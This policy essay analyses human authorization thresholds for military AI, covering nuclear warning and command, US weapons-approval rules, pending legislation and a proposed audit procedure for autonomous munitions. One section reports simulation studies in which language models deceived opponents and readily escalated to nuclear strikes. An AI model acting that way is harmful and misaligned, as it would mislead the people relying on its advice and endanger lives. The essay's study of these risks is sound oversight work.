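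The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If leaders in a crisis believe that the daily chance of an attack is one in 1,000, an alarm from a single sensor would seem to them 91% likely to be real. An assessment tool that exaggerates the enemy's hostility could therefore lead them to act on an alarm they would otherwise have dismissed, even though the sensor has not changed.

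### Petrov and Perimeter

*The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz) recounts how Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Serpukhov-15 command center outside Moscow just after midnight on September 26, 1983. Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently caused the false signals.

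Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report. Because his job was part of the warning step, a ban on AI launch decisions would allow a government to replace him with software.

Petrov could consult a second kind of sensor, and he knew what an American attack ought to look like. A program checking each satellite signal would lack both advantages. Still, better software might have recognized the sunlight, and a more obedient officer might have passed on the alarm.

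The Soviet Union took a different approach with Perimeter, a system often called the Dead Hand, brought into service in the 1980s. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers, and their accounts differ. In the usual version, leaders switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions, and the system checks whether it can still reach the high command. If it detects explosions and cannot reach the command, authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker, who can then launch rockets that fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

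On this account, machines handle the warning and much of the execution, and the duty officers give the order. Perimeter would then satisfy the Biden–Xi wording. It might fail the Western wording of 2022, because nobody outside the bunker checks the information the officers act on. If Perimeter has a fully automatic mode, as some accounts say, it would fail both.

### The case for automation

The best argument for a system like Perimeter is that it can make leaders more patient. A president who believes that an enemy could destroy the government and its missiles in one strike has a reason to fire as soon as an alarm sounds. If the system makes retaliation certain even after such a strike, the president can wait to see whether the alarm is real.

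Submarines with human crews provide much of the same reassurance, and a government can also authorize surviving officers in advance to strike back. This reassurance would be weaker if AI made submarines and mobile launchers easier to find. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report, treats the ability to strike back after an attack as a separate area of risk from command systems.

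In the invented figures above, the chance of an attack is one in a million a day, or about one in 2,740 a year. Automatic retaliation that deterred every attack would still do more harm than good if its yearly chance of launching by mistake were higher than that, assuming that an attack and a mistaken launch would be equally terrible. No test could establish such a low error rate for a system that has never faced a real attack.

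A second argument for automation is that a machine could respond in time when warning is short. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps 12 minutes. If detection, checking and briefing take ten minutes and carrying out an order takes five, the president has 15 minutes to decide in the first case and none in the second.

But a machine answering after two minutes would have only two minutes' worth of evidence. A government can instead use faster software at the early steps and give the leader the time saved. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately but warned that its speed could also shorten the time to deliberate, according to Karim's *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Whether leaders get more time or less depends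 on whether commanders keep the old deadlines. Experts at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable, summarized in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), also saw both risks to reduce in nuclear command and areas where AI could be useful.

The other remedy is to avoid plans that require a launch before the enemy's missiles land. India has long promoted a UN resolution on taking nuclear weapons off high alert. Nuclear powers that fear losing their land-based missiles have resisted such steps. Automation does not remove that fear for a side that lacks automation.

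### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

No nuclear power has announced a plan to let a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, order a launch. But staff officers could ask one to draft options, so its advice matters at the third step.

In the largest recent test, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play through simulated nuclear crises for more than 300 turns in total. The models deceived their opponents and reasoned about what the other side was thinking. Each had a recognizable style, but all three readily crossed the nuclear threshold, according to the summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

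Earlier work with weaker models had similar results. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues gave five models the roles of eight invented countries in a 14-day simulation that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no initial conflict. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes with nuclear weapons. None became less aggressive during a simulation, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted the models' choices.

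These results are a reason to distrust the models' advice, but they do not show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Turns in the same game depend on one another, so 300 turns are much weaker evidence than 300 separate crises would be. A model may also treat the exercise as a game to win, as human players sometimes do. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts and found that the models "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario".

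That sensitivity may be the more useful finding for someone writing a rule. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes another study in which a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the country a model represented also affected its aggression. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* notes that Payne's crises were all in English and asks whether prompting a model in Japanese could make it more restrained. A president would not expect advice on nuclear war to depend on the model's supplier or on the wording or language of the question.

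A force that uses such a model should therefore rerun the same scenarios after every update. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which has scenarios on escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control, could be a basis for these tests. A good score would not justify letting the model remove options from the list.

### A threshold for each step

A government could replace the single ban with a separate rule for each step. The following model is illustrative.

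| Step | Model rule |
|---|---|
| Warning | An officer confirms an alarm only after checking a second sensor that shares no software or training data with the first |
| Assessment | A named officer signs the judgement and reports the evidence against it |
| Options | People choose the targets and prepare the list, which always includes waiting; software may add options but not remove them |
| Order | Only the head of state or government, or a lawful successor, may give it |
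| Execution | Two people at separate posts check the order and act on it |

The warning rule would be the most expensive because it requires two separately developed systems. It could also delay a response if one sensor failed, so the government would have to decide in advance whether an alarm from a single sensor is ever enough to justify a response. On the figures above, it is not, since 99 out of 100 such alarms would be false.

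### Cyberattacks and attacks on command systems

None of the nuclear promises clearly covers an attack that uses a conventional weapon or code to disable an enemy's nuclear warning system. The Senate's ban does not cover it either, because no nuclear weapon is launched or detonated. Bessent's "major military actions" might include such an attack, but neither government has defined the phrase. Su and colleagues also assess non-nuclear weapons that use AI as a separate source of nuclear risk.

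A better test is to treat an action as strategic if a reasonable opponent could mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack, or if it could take away the opponent's ability to detect an attack, command its forces or retaliate. Such an action should need approval from the head of government, however small the weapon.

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and that an attacker would always cut both of two warning links first. Suppose also that ordinary faults silence each link on one day in 1,000, independently. If one link fails, the chance of an attack is about 0.1%. If both fail on the same day, it is about 50%, because a double fault is as rare as an attack. A cyber unit that cut both links to help a few bombers get through could therefore make its opponent think there was an even chance of nuclear war.

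| Action | Is it strategic? |
|---|---|
| A drone destroys the radar of an air-defense gun at the front | No, unless the radar also feeds the missile-warning network |
| A drone destroys a long-range warning radar | Yes |
| Spyware copies files from a nuclear command network | Yes, because the victim cannot tell whether the intruder plans to disable it |
| Defensive software disables a foreign server during an attack | Yes, if nobody has established what else the server does |

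The five steps also apply to cyber operations. An AI system can detect an intrusion, name the state behind it, propose a counterattack and carry it out within seconds. People need time to identify an attacker, and a third country may have routed the attack through the computers of the target's rival to start a conflict. Software can block traffic and isolate its owner's network without approval, because these actions affect only the owner's systems. Any action inside another state's network should require a person's approval. Self-spreading code also needs limits on where and how long it can run, since it may move from a conventional military network into a nuclear one that uses some of the same equipment.

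Commanders of autonomous weapons need a similar limit. The ICRC's proposal to restrict these weapons to military objectives by nature would still allow them to attack military radars, and software that recognizes a radar by its shape does not identify the network it serves. A permit that lists radars as a target type should therefore exclude the locations of known warning and command sites, and leave the decision to attack any radar whose network has not been identified to a human.

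## Putting the threshold into national law and weapons approval

Before a commander can permit a strike with a weapon, officials decide whether the force may have that weapon at all. They can reject one that leaves its users too little control. The United States has published its procedure for this decision in Directive 3000.09.

### Taking a munition through Directive 3000.09

Suppose the hypothetical unit were American and its loitering munition were new. The munition would be an autonomous weapon because it selects its own targets in area mode. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) would therefore require a senior review, even though the munition also has a confirm mode.

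| Stage | Who decides | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The undersecretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
| Testing | The military service that owns the weapon, under standards from Pentagon test offices | The weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts |
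| Before fielding | The undersecretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Test results, training, clear controls, a finished legal review and a plan to monitor the weapon in service |
| After a substantial change | The same officials, again at both stages | Whether new algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or enemy countermeasures take the weapon outside its earlier approval |

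The design must also keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intends. If the weapon cannot do that, it must end the engagement or request operator input. The example munition keeps searching when it loses its link, so it would pass only if its own software enforced those limits.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, though ordinary procurement rules still apply:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously;
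- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

The exemption therefore covers a ship's close-in gun but not a munition that searches a road for vehicles to attack. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons at all.

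The word "intended" leaves a possible loophole. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but this exemption depends on what the weapon's makers intend it to do. The munition's manufacturer could lock area mode, call it a future option and argue that only confirm mode counts. The program would have to document its claim to an exemption, but the directive does not require all three senior officials to approve that claim.

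Any of the officials who sign can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review in cases of urgent need. The testing rules, the separate duty of legal review and the general requirement of human judgment still apply. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers to the defense committees in Congress, including the weapon, the reason and the expected duration.

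Outsiders know little about how often the review happens. In 2019 they knew of no weapon that had gone through it, and in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, made the same correction about the 2012 version. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, also corrected news reports that US policy prohibits these weapons.

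The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires a human to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

Official statements encourage the mistaken belief. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", NDTV reported. That is the Pentagon's account of its current practice, but the directive would allow a weapon to select and strike targets autonomously once it had passed the review.

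In the example unit, a commander who signs a permit for one area-mode mission clearly exercises human judgment in this sense. A commander who approved all 240 area-mode munitions at the start of a quarter might also claim to, since the directive sets no maximum area, duration or number of engagements. The directive specifies who must approve the weapon but leaves the approval of each use to commanders and their rules of engagement. However, commanders must use a weapon in line with its testing and approval, so the three senior officials could set the missing limits by approving area mode only for, say, two-hour missions against tanks and artillery.

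### Testing and legal review in practice

The directive does not give an acceptable error rate either. It requires "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements and makes clear that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The research undersecretary oversees the setting of minimum reliability thresholds.

Checking that software meets a numerical threshold would take a lot of testing. Under the model permit described earlier, a commander should refuse to sign if the software misidentifies one civilian vehicle in a hundred, but might sign at one in a thousand. If testers show the software 300 civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 vehicles without a mistake. The vehicles, weather and camera angles must also resemble those the munition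 will meet, because 3,000 views of the same truck would reveal very little about the error rate on other vehicles.

Simulation makes it practical to run that many tests, and the directive encourages it for checking software changes. But a simulation contains only the kinds of traffic its designers thought of. The directive also requires proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways, and each correction then needs testing too.

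Paragraphs 37 to 39 of the set of elements adopted in Geneva deal with legal review and testing. The December 2025 draft covered significant changes to the targeting functions. The American rule on modified weapons is broader in one respect, because a new environment or new enemy countermeasures can require another senior review even if the software stays the same. For example, a munition approved for desert roads might need another review before the unit used it in a town.

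The American legal review begins before formal development, when lawyers can still get the design changed, and finishes before fielding. It is based on Pentagon directives rather than Article 36, and must cover domestic law as well as the law of war.

Pressure to approve weapons faster is growing. In the fall of 2026 the Pentagon issued a memorandum on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. According to the announcement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and safety reviewers should not repeat their work unless a material change creates a new risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone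 guidance*).

Sharing earlier results is sensible when two bases buy the same jammer, and ten days may be plenty to review a simple weapon with a complete file. Ten days may not be enough for software that picks its own targets, because lawyers would have to understand what the tests did not cover. Many counter-drone weapons qualify for the defensive exemptions from senior review, so the legal and safety reviews are among the few checks left. Under the memorandum, approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk and justify every refusal in writing, which may make it easier for a reviewer with doubts to approve a weapon than to refuse it.

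The Pentagon also has few people to do this work. KJZZ reported that its responsible-AI division had permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. Auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration's 2026 budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds.

### The order to rewrite the directive

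President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new version must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". That policy also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and holds commanders accountable for their lawful use.

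The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A strict drafter could use that definition to reject a munition that nobody can communicate with after launch, while a more permissive one could count a software fix before the next mission as corrective action. How the definition applies may remain partly secret, because the president also ordered a classified annex.

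As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. Congress may learn of a revision before the public does, because the defense secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it.

Other Pentagon documents suggest which way the revision may go. The targeting doctrine revised in April states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. On September 30 Hegseth ordered preparations for an autonomous warfare command, together with a new way of buying weapons that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

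Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but he said people must be confident that it will use violence only where they intend (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for updating the Pentagon directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

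The exemptions are the first thing to check in a new version. If the Pentagon added loitering munitions to the exempt list, the example munition would no longer need signatures from three senior officials, even if the sentence about human judgment stayed the same.

### The Senate's rules for conventional weapons

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 would put the existing review into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also specify how a weapon must be designed to allow for human judgment. The right-hand column below shows how the provisions would apply to the example munition.

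| Provision | Likely effect on the example munition |
|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the system and receive adequate monitoring data | The crew needs a live view in area mode |
| Operators can intervene or terminate | The existing abort function probably qualifies while the link lasts |
| Fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control | The setting that lets it attack after losing its link would be hard to defend |
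| The system keeps records of target-selection data and logic | It has to send its data back before it explodes |
| The Pentagon's operational test office ensures that it works against adaptive enemies | The manufacturer's own tests would not be enough |
| A central repository collects failures, unintended behavior and near misses | The unit reports a munition that locked onto a bus, even if the crew aborted in time |

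These provisions are stricter than the directive, which lets a commander exercise all the required judgment before launch. How much stricter depends on whether a weapon must "allow for" supervision even under the jamming it will probably face. If it must, the military could not use area mode in much of a modern war, but if supervision only has to be possible when the radio works, almost any munition with a data link complies.

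The bill would not stop the military from adopting autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Besides the ban on nuclear launch decisions, it would prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Like the directive, the prohibition therefore depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

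The rules had support from both parties in committee. They largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft, and they include much of Senator Kelly's proposal. On July 14, however, a motion for the Senate to begin considering the whole defense bill received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026).

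In November the two chambers were still negotiating a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported that around December 5, twelve senators were asking congressional leaders to remove unrelated provisions on Israel. Negotiators could still weaken or drop the rules on autonomy as well.

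If the bill fails, Congress may take up the rules again in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). But President Trump could veto a later bill, and by then the Pentagon may have rewritten the directive that the Senate wanted to preserve.

### The Anthropic dispute, a threshold set by contract

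Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sought assurances in its contract with the Pentagon that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, AP reported.

On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defense contractors and suppliers from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The designation is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued over these measures. Even if the company won completely, the Pentagon might not have to accept its terms, because a court can overturn the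 measures without requiring the government to buy Anthropic's technology.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither the public nor the troops choose a supplier's executives. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander might have to check several contracts before using one system. A supplier able to switch off its software during an operation could also put soldiers in danger.

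Anthropic's position is strongest on reliability, because the developer of a model may know better than its customer how often the model fails, and manufacturers of other dangerous products restrict how customers use them. A contract can also cover general-purpose software that is not part of a weapon, which the directive leaves out.

Still, the company's limit would have been narrow. A ban on use in fully autonomous weapons would probably not affect a system that proposes a thousand targets for officers to approve, since a human formally decides on each. The ban would also need a definition of "fully autonomous". The example munition in confirm mode would presumably be acceptable, but the contract would have to specify what happens when it loses its link.

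The June memorandum targeted this kind of limit across the government. Under it, no company may be able to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law permits, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

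The rule on modifications is useful for a human authorization threshold, because a supplier's unannounced update could change which objects a system proposes as targets. The wording on preventing use is more troublesome. It forbids a remote off switch and, if read broadly, also forbids a contract clause that gives the supplier a right to object.

### British and Chinese rules

The British defense ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, covers AI across British defense, including software that only recommends targets. It requires defense organizations to assess ethical risks and put named senior officers in charge of responsible AI. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which Britain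 has joined, also obliges it to review new weapons.

China's best-known criteria come from a working paper it submitted in Geneva in 2022. The paper calls an autonomous weapon unacceptable if it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently has to meet all five conditions to count as unacceptable, and few armies would want a weapon that does. Under the paper, humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

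When jamming cuts its link, the example munition fits neither Chinese category, because nobody can suspend it, but it does not learn and its attacks are not indiscriminate by design. British policy could allow area mode if the ministry judged the commander's limits adequate for the setting. The American directive could also allow area mode after both rounds of signatures.

The Chinese paper is a negotiating position addressed to other governments. It does not identify who in the Chinese military approves a weapon or what tests they require. The British and American documents are orders to each ministry's staff, so an auditor or a legislator can at least ask whether the staff followed them.

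### Who can waive a threshold and who can enforce it

The United States could use a directive, a statute or a contract to bar the example munition from attacking after it loses its link unless a commander has signed a permit.

| | Who can waive it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The official it names, or a superior who changes it | The chain of command, by refusing approval or disciplining those who disobey |
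| Statute | Only an official to whom the statute gives that power, on its terms | Congress, through hearings and funding; prosecutors or courts where the law provides for it |
| Contract | The government and the supplier, by agreement | Either party, in court or by ending the contract |

A directive works well against a crew that changes the setting on its own, because the crew's superiors can punish it, but it is weak against a defense secretary who wants the setting changed. NSPM-11 has the same weakness, since it expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

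A statute can bind the secretary, but someone still has to discover any breach. American courts would rarely hear a case brought by a civilian harmed abroad, and legislators cannot respond to a setting that nobody reports to them. The Senate's incident repository and the existing duty to report waivers are therefore important to enforcement. A statute that let the secretary waive the rule whenever national security required would restrain the Pentagon little more than the directive does.

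A supplier can enforce a contract's limits on use only if it can see how the weapon is used. The company that wrote the munition's software may never learn how a unit uses it on a classified mission, and it could lose the government's business by objecting. The contract would be more useful for technical conditions that the government itself wants. For example, it could require the supplier to deliver the munition with the lost-link attack disabled and leave it disabled until the official named in the directive approves a change in writing.

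## Auditing autonomy levels every quarter

A directive, statute or contract can bar the example munition from attacking after it loses its link, but the ban has little effect if a crew changes the setting and nobody notices. Auditors from outside the unit compare what its weapons did, and how much they did without a human, with what officials had approved.

No armed force is known to audit autonomy levels every quarter, and three US Senate bills from June 2026 would not require it. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) comes closest. It would require quarterly reviews of training and doctrine and quarterly tests of resistance to cyberattack. Every six months, the Pentagon would also have to list the fielded weapons it could not certify as compliant. Senator Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) provides for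 reports on autonomous weapons every six months. The Coons–Reed *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) requires only an annual report and makes each weapon's approval valid for three years.

Anyone who wants a quarterly audit of engagements therefore has to design it, and can borrow from nuclear inspection, aviation safety and government auditing. The Pentagon has accepted part of the idea. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) says the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy includes the principles of GAO's accountability framework, which covers AI from design through continuous monitoring after deployment. But by April 2026 the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

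### The procedure

1. List the unit's weapons and the software version on each. Auditors count the munitions in stock at the start of the quarter, add deliveries and subtract what is left. If the unit started with 200, received 650 and has 250 left, it used 600, whatever its logs show.
2. Compare each version with its approved function profile, the record of whether a person or the machine searches, identifies, selects, engages and aborts. Auditors read the settings from the weapons themselves.
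3. Draw a random sample from the list of munitions used. Auditors do this after the quarter ends, so that nobody in the unit knows in advance which records they will read.
4. Match each sampled log to a permit or an individual approval, and to a named person who had the authority to give it at that time.
5. Run seeded tests on the operators, and replay test footage through the installed software.
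6. Report breaches to the unit's commander and to the officials who approved the weapon. If the fault may still be present, auditors report it the same day.
7. Suspend the weapon or one of its modes, or reapprove it for another quarter.

In the second step, auditors measure the autonomy of each function separately, because a change in one may matter far more than a change in another. Conn (2025) points out in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that few people object to software that plans a robot's route, but many object to software that recognizes the faces of human targets.

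A useful headline figure for the example unit, whose numbers are all invented, is the share of launches in which the machine selected the target on its own. The changed lost-link default described earlier would raise that share from 40% to 55%. An auditor who read only the crews' menu choices would miss the increase.

In the fourth step, auditors look for permits that had expired, covered a different area or came from someone without authority. A company commander who hands over command on Monday and signs a permit on Tuesday commits a breach, even if the target is lawful. Australia's defense policy already has rules that would help auditors check this. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the policy requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each AI-enabled function, and officers must document each delegation and transfer of accountability.

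The fifth step uses seeded tests to check the operators and replayed footage to check the software. The footage should come from where the unit is now fighting. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A weapon using that model could pass the first four steps with every version number and signature in order.

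The last step needs a clear rule on what happens to a weapon that fails. Under Schiff's bill, if the defense secretary could not attest that a weapon already in use complied, the Pentagon would have to "immediately cease all use" of it. But the secretary would also have to send Congress a plan that includes any justification for continuing to use it in the meantime, so a commander could not tell whether the weapon was available.

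Auditors should be able to suspend a single mode. If a fault affects only how the munition behaves without a link, they can withdraw area mode and leave confirm mode in service. The unit would then keep some of the weapon's capability, so auditors would have less reason to hesitate.

The rule also has to cover late audits. If approval continues until someone withdraws it, the force benefits from delaying the audit. Letting approval lapse at the end of the quarter gives the force a reason to cooperate, but a late audit could then leave soldiers without a weapon in the middle of a battle. A reasonable compromise is to let approval lapse but allow one 30-day extension, for confirm mode only.

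### What the log should record

Kelly's bill and Schiff's have almost the same test for records. Both require data on target selection, the system's decision logic and the operators' actions, in enough detail for someone to review compliance after an engagement. In practice, that means at least these fields:

| Stage | Fields |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Munition serial number; software version and settings; permit number and limits; approver's name and authority |
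| Review | Images and warnings shown; AI tools that contributed; evidence from outside those tools; times of opening and decision; other targets open; decision and reason |
| Flight | Position; state of the link; objects the software considered; object it selected, with the camera footage |
| End | Abort orders and their result; time and place of impact; later assessment of damage and civilian harm |

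The United States could soon require the field for outside evidence by law. In July 2026 three members of the House introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Checking whether commanders had done so would require that field.

"Decision logic" is the hardest item to record because a neural network has no readable list of reasons for its output. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional commission in September that small changes in the input can substantially change what such software produces, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). He also said that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system reached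 a recommendation. Auditors therefore need more than a summary such as "tank, 94%"; they need the original footage and the exact software version to rerun the decision.

The difficulty is getting the footage off a munition that is about to explode, often while an enemy is jamming its radio. Storing the footage is easy. Thirty seconds of video at five megabits a second takes up about 19 megabytes, so clips from all 600 munitions would total about 11 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

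The crew should not hold the only copy of the log. Blycha and colleagues propose that a system record each approval against a named officer, along with the version of the rules that applied and a digital fingerprint of the data behind the decision. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. If the unit sends these codes to the auditors every day, nobody can rewrite a log undetected at the end of the quarter. Nobody has yet tested this design in war, and its full application to lethal autonomous weapons awaits a second paper.

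### Measures

A quarter's results for the example unit might look like this:

| Measure | Invented result | What auditors should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the machine selected alone | 240 of 600 launches | Does this match the modes the crews chose? |
| Review time | Median of 75 seconds, but 30 of 360 reviews took less than a minute | How did 30 reviews get past the one-minute minimum? |
| Refusal rate | 18 of 360 proposals | Were these the wrong proposals? |
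| Aborts | 9 ordered, 6 successful | Did the other three orders come too late, or had the link failed? |
| Engagements outside limits | 2 in a sample of 132 | Which limits, and did one fault cause both? |
| Missing records | 13 in a sample of 132 | Did jamming cut the record short, or did someone fail to save it? |

None of these figures is enough by itself to show that humans were in control. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the same commission, Military Times reported. In this example, the median review time looks acceptable, and only the fastest reviews reveal a problem. Auditors should therefore check the extremes as well as the averages, and compare each figure with earlier quarters and similar units.

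Audits should also count near misses, as the Senate's proposed incident repository would. Even if three failed aborts in a quarter harmed nobody, the next commander could use them to judge how far to rely on the abort button.

### How many engagements to check

Software can compare every log with its permit and flag an attack that was too late, too far away or against the wrong type of target. A person still has to judge whether the approver had adequate evidence and whether the object in the footage was a tank. If each check takes half an hour, checking all 600 would take 300 hours, so auditors will probably review a sample.

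Suppose that 12 of the 600 engagements broke the rules, counting each launch as one engagement. If auditors draw 132 at random, 468 remain outside the sample. The chance that all 12 breaches are among those 468 is

(468 ÷ 600) × (467 ÷ 599) × … × (457 ÷ 589) ≈ 0.049.

The sample therefore has about a 95.1% chance of including at least one breach. With a sample of 131 engagements, the chance would be just under 95%. If only six engagements broke the rules, the auditors would need to check 235 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

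| Breaches among 600 engagements | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one | Time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 56 | 28 hours |
| 12 | 132 | 66 hours |
| 6 | 235 | 118 hours |
| 3 | 379 | 190 hours |
| 1 | 570 | 285 hours |

Sampling finds common faults with little effort but often misses rare ones. To be 95% sure of finding a single unlawful attack, auditors would have to check almost every attack. For rare and serious errors, they should therefore rely more on incident reports and on software that reads every log.

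If auditors check 132 engagements and find no breach, some may still have occurred that quarter, but the auditors can be 95% confident that there were no more than 11. If they find one, that limit rises to 19. Both limits assume that auditors recognize every breach in the sample. If they overlook one in five, the chance that a sample of 132 reveals at least one of the 12 breaches falls to about 90%.

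The calculation assumes that auditors draw individual engagements. Drawing whole missions would be more convenient, since a unit is likely to file its records that way. Suppose the unit launched all its munitions in 50 missions of 12 each, and all 12 breaches happened in one mission because somebody loaded the wrong map. Auditors who drew 11 missions would still check 132 munitions, but their chance of drawing the mission with the breaches would be only 11 in 50, or 22%.

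### What missing logs do to the calculation

If logs disappear at random, a random sample of the surviving logs is also a random sample of all 600 engagements, so a sample of 132 still has a 95% chance of including a breach.

But logs rarely disappear at random. In the example unit, a munition sends its records over the same link that its operator uses to control it. If a quarter of the 240 munitions in area mode lose that link, the auditors have no record of the last minutes of 60 flights. On those same flights, the machine chose the target and nobody could stop it. If all 12 breaches happened on those flights, the auditors would find none even if they read all 540 complete logs instead of a sample, and the unit would receive a perfect report.

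The auditors therefore have to draw the sample from the stock count. A sample of 132 from all 600 munitions would include about 13 of the flights with incomplete records. The auditors could not say what happened on those flights, but they could report that they were unable to check about a tenth of the unit's engagements.

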